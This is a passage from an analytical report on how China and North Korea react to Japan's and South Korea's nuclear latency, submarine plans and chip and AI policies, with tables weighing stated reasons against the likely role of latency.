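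Relations have since improved. Lee Jae Myung and Xi Jinping held their third summit in November 2026, and Lee said that trade had risen by nearly 50 percent in the first half of the year (Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee tells Xi that peace on Korean Peninsula serves shared interests*). Dai's main concern that month was again the alliance. Kim (2026) reports in *Chinese envoy warns US-Korea alliance shouldn't become 'tool' against China* that Dai feared Washington would give its forces in South Korea a wider role directed at China, and that he urged Seoul to keep its strategic autonomy.

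Outside experts also attribute China's interest in the submarines mainly to the alliance. Stephen Nagy, a professor in Tokyo, thought they would greatly improve the joint underwater capabilities of American and South Korean forces, so China would have to spend more on hunting submarines. He did not expect them to threaten the Chinese navy's advantage in numbers. Liselotte Odgaard of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, said they would help the United States deter China over a wider area. KBS World's *Hàn Quốc sở hữu tàu ngầm hạt nhân có thể* summarizes their comments to the *South China Morning Post*.

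### How North Korea uses its neighbors' plans

Since at least 2004, North Korea has cited South Korean nuclear work to excuse its own. That September, after Seoul disclosed its secret enrichment and plutonium experiments, a North Korean diplomat at the UN warned of a nuclear arms race in northeast Asia. Pyongyang then refused to return to talks about its own program until the South Korean experiments had been fully explained. The experiments were tiny, and North Korea had already left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so although they gave it a convenient argument, they probably didn't change its plans.

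Seoul's nuclear submarine plan has provided a stronger argument. In August 2026 Jang Kum-chol, a North Korean vice foreign minister, said that Seoul's real aim was to escape its limits on enrichment and reprocessing and eventually arm itself. He concluded that having "unparalleled power" was his country's most responsible way to prevent war (Mahmud, *North Korea denounces Seoul's nuclear submarine program, warns of 'unparalleled power'*, 2026). He also threatened retaliation that no enemy could survive (Prokerala, *North Korea vows to secure 'unparalleled' retaliatory capability*, 2026). The South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo interpreted the statement as an attempt to keep Seoul from acquiring a latent nuclear capability.

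According to IANS, South Korea's foreign ministry replied that the submarines would carry conventional weapons, that the plan complied with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and that it would keep consulting the IAEA. This answers the charge about submarines but not the one about enrichment. Jang exaggerated in calling a bomb the goal, but many South Korean politicians openly want the option of building one.

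In September a North Korean commentator cited Japan's submarine plans as well as South Korea's to argue that Pyongyang must improve its nuclear forces "both in quality and quantity" (The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams US over S. Korea, Japan's nuclear submarine push* (2026)). Two weeks later the foreign ministry called Washington's approval of the South Korean plan "a dangerous development" (AsiaOne's *North Korea says US approval for South Korea's nuclear submarine increases regional instability* (2026)). Both statements mainly blamed the United States and AUKUS.

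North Korea's nuclear-powered submarine program came before South Korea's. Kim Jong Un announced in January 2021 that the design of a nuclear-powered submarine was complete, more than four years before Trump approved South Korea's plan. In December 2025 state media showed him inspecting an 8,700-tonne hull. South Korea says its submarines are meant to counter North Korean ones that can launch nuclear missiles. If either program prompted the other, North Korea's more likely prompted South Korea's.

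### Military moves and new weapons

Chinese military pressure on Japan also increased after Takaichi's remarks on Taiwan. In December 2025 Chinese fighters from an aircraft carrier aimed their fire-control radar at Japanese aircraft near Okinawa, and Chinese and Russian bombers flew together near Japan a few days later. In July 2026 a Chinese submarine test-fired a strategic missile in the Pacific. China's foreign ministry spokeswoman called the launch routine and said it was not aimed at any country, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM says PLA Navy submarine-launched strategic missile test is routine*. Japan, Australia and New Zealand criticized the launch.

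A China Daily editorial, *Japan's nuclear ambitions must be nipped in the bud* (2026), mocked the Japanese reaction and accused Koizumi of exploiting the security situation to float the idea of a bomb. It treats Japan's fear of Chinese missiles as a pretext, while officials in Beijing present their own fear of Japanese plutonium as genuine. Each government can fear the other and also find that fear politically useful.

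Chinese officials haven't publicly linked new nuclear weapons to Japan's latency. In October, a reporter asked about China's newest nuclear submarine and noted that its disclosure had coincided with a US-Japan exercise. Zhang Xiaogang did not accept the connection. He said such submarines helped China deal with "a complex external environment" (Global Times' *Chinese Defense Ministry responds to media report*).

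North Korea had carried out more than ten ballistic missile launches in 2026 by late September, according to ABC Color's *Pionyang dice que el visto bueno de EEUU de submarinos nucleares* (2026). It fired about 70 ballistic missiles in 2022, long before the submarine deal, so the deal cannot explain why it tests so many.

### Did latency cause these responses?

The table puts each case in one class and compares the government's stated reason with the role that latency probably played.

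| Response | Class | Stated reason | Role of latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese protests about plutonium, 2014 | Words | Size and quality of the stock | Large |
| Chinese defense ministry warnings, 2026 | Words | Plutonium, Koizumi's remarks, US nuclear protection | Partial |
| Chinese ambassador on South Korea's submarines, 2025 | Words | Nonproliferation and regional stability | Small |
| North Korean threats over the submarines, 2026 | Words | Enrichment, AUKUS | Partial |
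| Chinese speech at a UN committee, 2015 | Diplomacy | Size of the stock | Large |
| Chinese working paper and UN speeches, 2026 | Diplomacy | Plutonium, review of Japan's principles | Partial |
| North Korean refusal of talks, 2004 | Diplomacy | South Korean experiments | Mostly a pretext |
| Chinese penalties on South Korea, 2016–17 | Economic | American missile defense | None |
| Chinese limits on travel and seafood, 2025 | Economic | Taiwan, Fukushima water | None |
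| Chinese bans on dual-use exports, 2026 | Economic | Taiwan, remilitarization, nuclear ambitions | Small |
| Chinese radar incident and bomber flight, 2025 | Military | Described as normal training | None visible |
| Chinese and North Korean missile launches, 2026 | Military | Routine training; defense against the United States and its allies | None visible |
| New Chinese and North Korean submarines | Own arsenal | External threats | None visible |

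Timing is the best evidence that latency was not the main cause of the harder line. The separated plutonium Japan owned fell about 7 percent, from 47.8 tonnes at the end of 2014 to 44.4 tonnes at the end of 2024, yet Chinese penalties became much harsher from November 2025. The change was in Japanese politics, including Takaichi's remarks on Taiwan, a senior official's comment in December 2025 that Japan should have nuclear weapons, and the review of the non-nuclear principles.

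The Taiwan dispute and the American alliance also explain China's different responses to Australia and South Korea better than latency does. China has repeatedly put Australia's AUKUS submarines on the agenda of the IAEA's board since 2021, although Australia has no enrichment or reprocessing plant. China has responded much more mildly to South Korea, which wants both nuclear-powered submarines and enrichment. Australia's submarines will use weapon-grade uranium, which gives China a real nonproliferation argument, but they could also fight China alongside the United States. South Korean President Lee has avoided remarks about Taiwan like those of Japanese Prime Minister Takaichi.

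China's treatment of North Korea, which has nuclear weapons, also suggests that China cares more about whose side a country is on than about how close it is to a bomb. Neither side publicly mentioned denuclearization at a summit between Xi and Kim around the beginning of December 2026. When asked whether Beijing now accepted North Korea as a nuclear power, the Chinese embassy in Seoul referred to its ambassador's recent statement that China's support for the Non-Proliferation Treaty had not changed (The Korea Times, *Chinese Embassy reiterates support for Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty regarding North Korea*, 2026).

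Japan's latency still makes its statements about nuclear weapons matter more, because it already has enough plutonium to build them. If a country without plutonium talked about nuclear weapons "without taboo", China could wait to see whether it started building plants. Lu (2026), in *Revising the Three Non-Nuclear Principles*, a Xinhua opinion column, argues that American nuclear weapons in Japan would give the country operational experience and so activate its "latent nuclear weapons capability". That is doubtful for port visits, since American crews would keep control of the weapons. But because Japan has plutonium, Chinese writers can describe a change in alliance policy as a step toward a Japanese bomb, as Lu does.

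The United States has also tried to use Japan's latency to influence China. Fuhrmann recounts that Joe Biden, as vice president, told Xi that Japan could build nuclear weapons "virtually overnight" if China did not help restrain North Korea. China supported tougher UN sanctions on North Korea in 2016 and 2017, but North Korea also carried out three nuclear tests in those years, so there is no way to tell whether the warning made a difference.

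### The evidence on arms races

American intelligence analysts warned in 1981 that the appearance of latent states "could initiate a process of destabilizing counter-actions". Fuhrmann found that rivals of restrained latent states were less likely to build nuclear weapons, which limits the warning to states that are racing for a bomb. He classifies a program as unrestrained only if leaders have decided to build a bomb, give the effort high priority, have broad domestic support for it, and do not intend to reverse course. Leaders of a restrained state can still show some interest in a bomb, so Japan counts as restrained despite Koizumi's remarks.

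The finding applies poorly to China because China tested its first bomb in 1964, more than a decade before Japan could reprocess fuel. Japan's latency could only have influenced how many weapons China built afterwards. The table compares Japan's plutonium with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimates of China's arsenal.

| Period | Japan's separated plutonium (tonnes) | China's warheads |
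|---|---|---|
| Turn of 2015 | 47.8 | 260 |
| Turn of 2018 | 47.3 | 280 |
| Turn of 2025 | 44.4 | 600 |

China's arsenal more than doubled while Japan's stock shrank slightly. Most analysts attribute the growth to China's rivalry with the United States, particularly its fear that American missile defenses and accurate weapons could prevent it from retaliating. Japan matters to that rivalry because it hosts American forces. Data from three dates cannot rule out that China also worries about a Japanese bomb, but they show no sign of it.

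North Korea is harder to reconcile with Fuhrmann's result. It first tested a bomb in 2006, when Japan had been latent and restrained for almost 30 years, so Japanese restraint evidently did not stop it. But the result is only a tendency, and North Korea's leaders have consistently described the United States as the main threat. American forces in South Korea and Japan would have given them a motive to build a bomb even if neither country had ever separated any plutonium.

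The clearest competition over latent capabilities is between America's allies. South Korea has compared its rights with Japan's since 1975. In November 2025, soon after Trump approved South Korea's submarines, Koizumi pointed to South Korea and Australia and argued that Japan should consider such submarines too. Each government wants to avoid having fewer privileges than the other, though neither sees the other as its main enemy. Every concession Washington makes to one strengthens the other's case.

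### Reactions to chips and AI

China reacts strongly to its neighbors' chip policies when they limit what it can buy. In July 2023 Japan began to require export licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. That month China announced that it would require licenses to export gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use. It cited national security and said it was not targeting any country, but the timing suggested retaliation against Japan, the United States and the Netherlands. In January 2026, a day after the ban on dual-use exports, China began an anti-dumping investigation into Japanese dichlorosilane, a chipmaking chemical. Officials said Chinese producers had complained about falling prices.

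Taiwan's chip policies provoke similar objections. Beijing condemned Taiwan's June 2025 restrictions on exports to Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. Chinese officials have also accused Taiwan's government of giving TSMC away to the United States by supporting the company's factories in Arizona. Both complaints concern access to chips and control over Taiwan, not the possibility of Taiwan training a powerful model.

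Beijing's approach to South Korean technology is friendlier. In November 2026, Dai called for more cooperation on the digital economy and scientific innovation, and for joint efforts to keep supply chains stable, according to Xinhua's *다이빙 주한 중국대사 "수교 35주년 계기로 중∙한 관계 발전에 새로운 동력 불어넣어야"* (2026). He was speaking generally, so this is only weak evidence of what Beijing thinks about South Korea's frontier project. Still, a government that saw the project as a strategic danger would be unlikely to offer help with digital technology without reservation.

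No prominent Chinese or North Korean statement describes Japan's Noetra or the South Korean frontier project as a strategic threat. China's February export ban covered two subsidiaries of NEC, one of Noetra's founders, but those subsidiaries make defense and space electronics, and the ban came five months before Noetra's launch. China has protested so readily about plutonium, radar and submarines that its silence about AI models probably reflects a lack of concern, though it could have worries it hasn't made public.

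China has good reasons not to worry yet. South Korea aims only to approach the best Chinese models, and Noetra is further behind. Chinese companies may gain from these efforts, since Japanese firms already adapt Alibaba's open-weight models.

North Korea has shown more interest in using AI than in stopping its neighbors from developing it. In 2025, Kim Jong Un watched tests of AI-equipped attack drones and called for faster development. OpenAI and Google have both reported that North Korean hackers use their models. A South Korean model that anyone could use might therefore help Pyongyang as much as it worried the leadership there.

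If South Korea built a model into its weapons, however, especially one that could track North Korean missile launchers, Pyongyang would have much the same reason to object as it has to American surveillance aircraft. It would then be reacting to a weapon already in use, not to AI latency.
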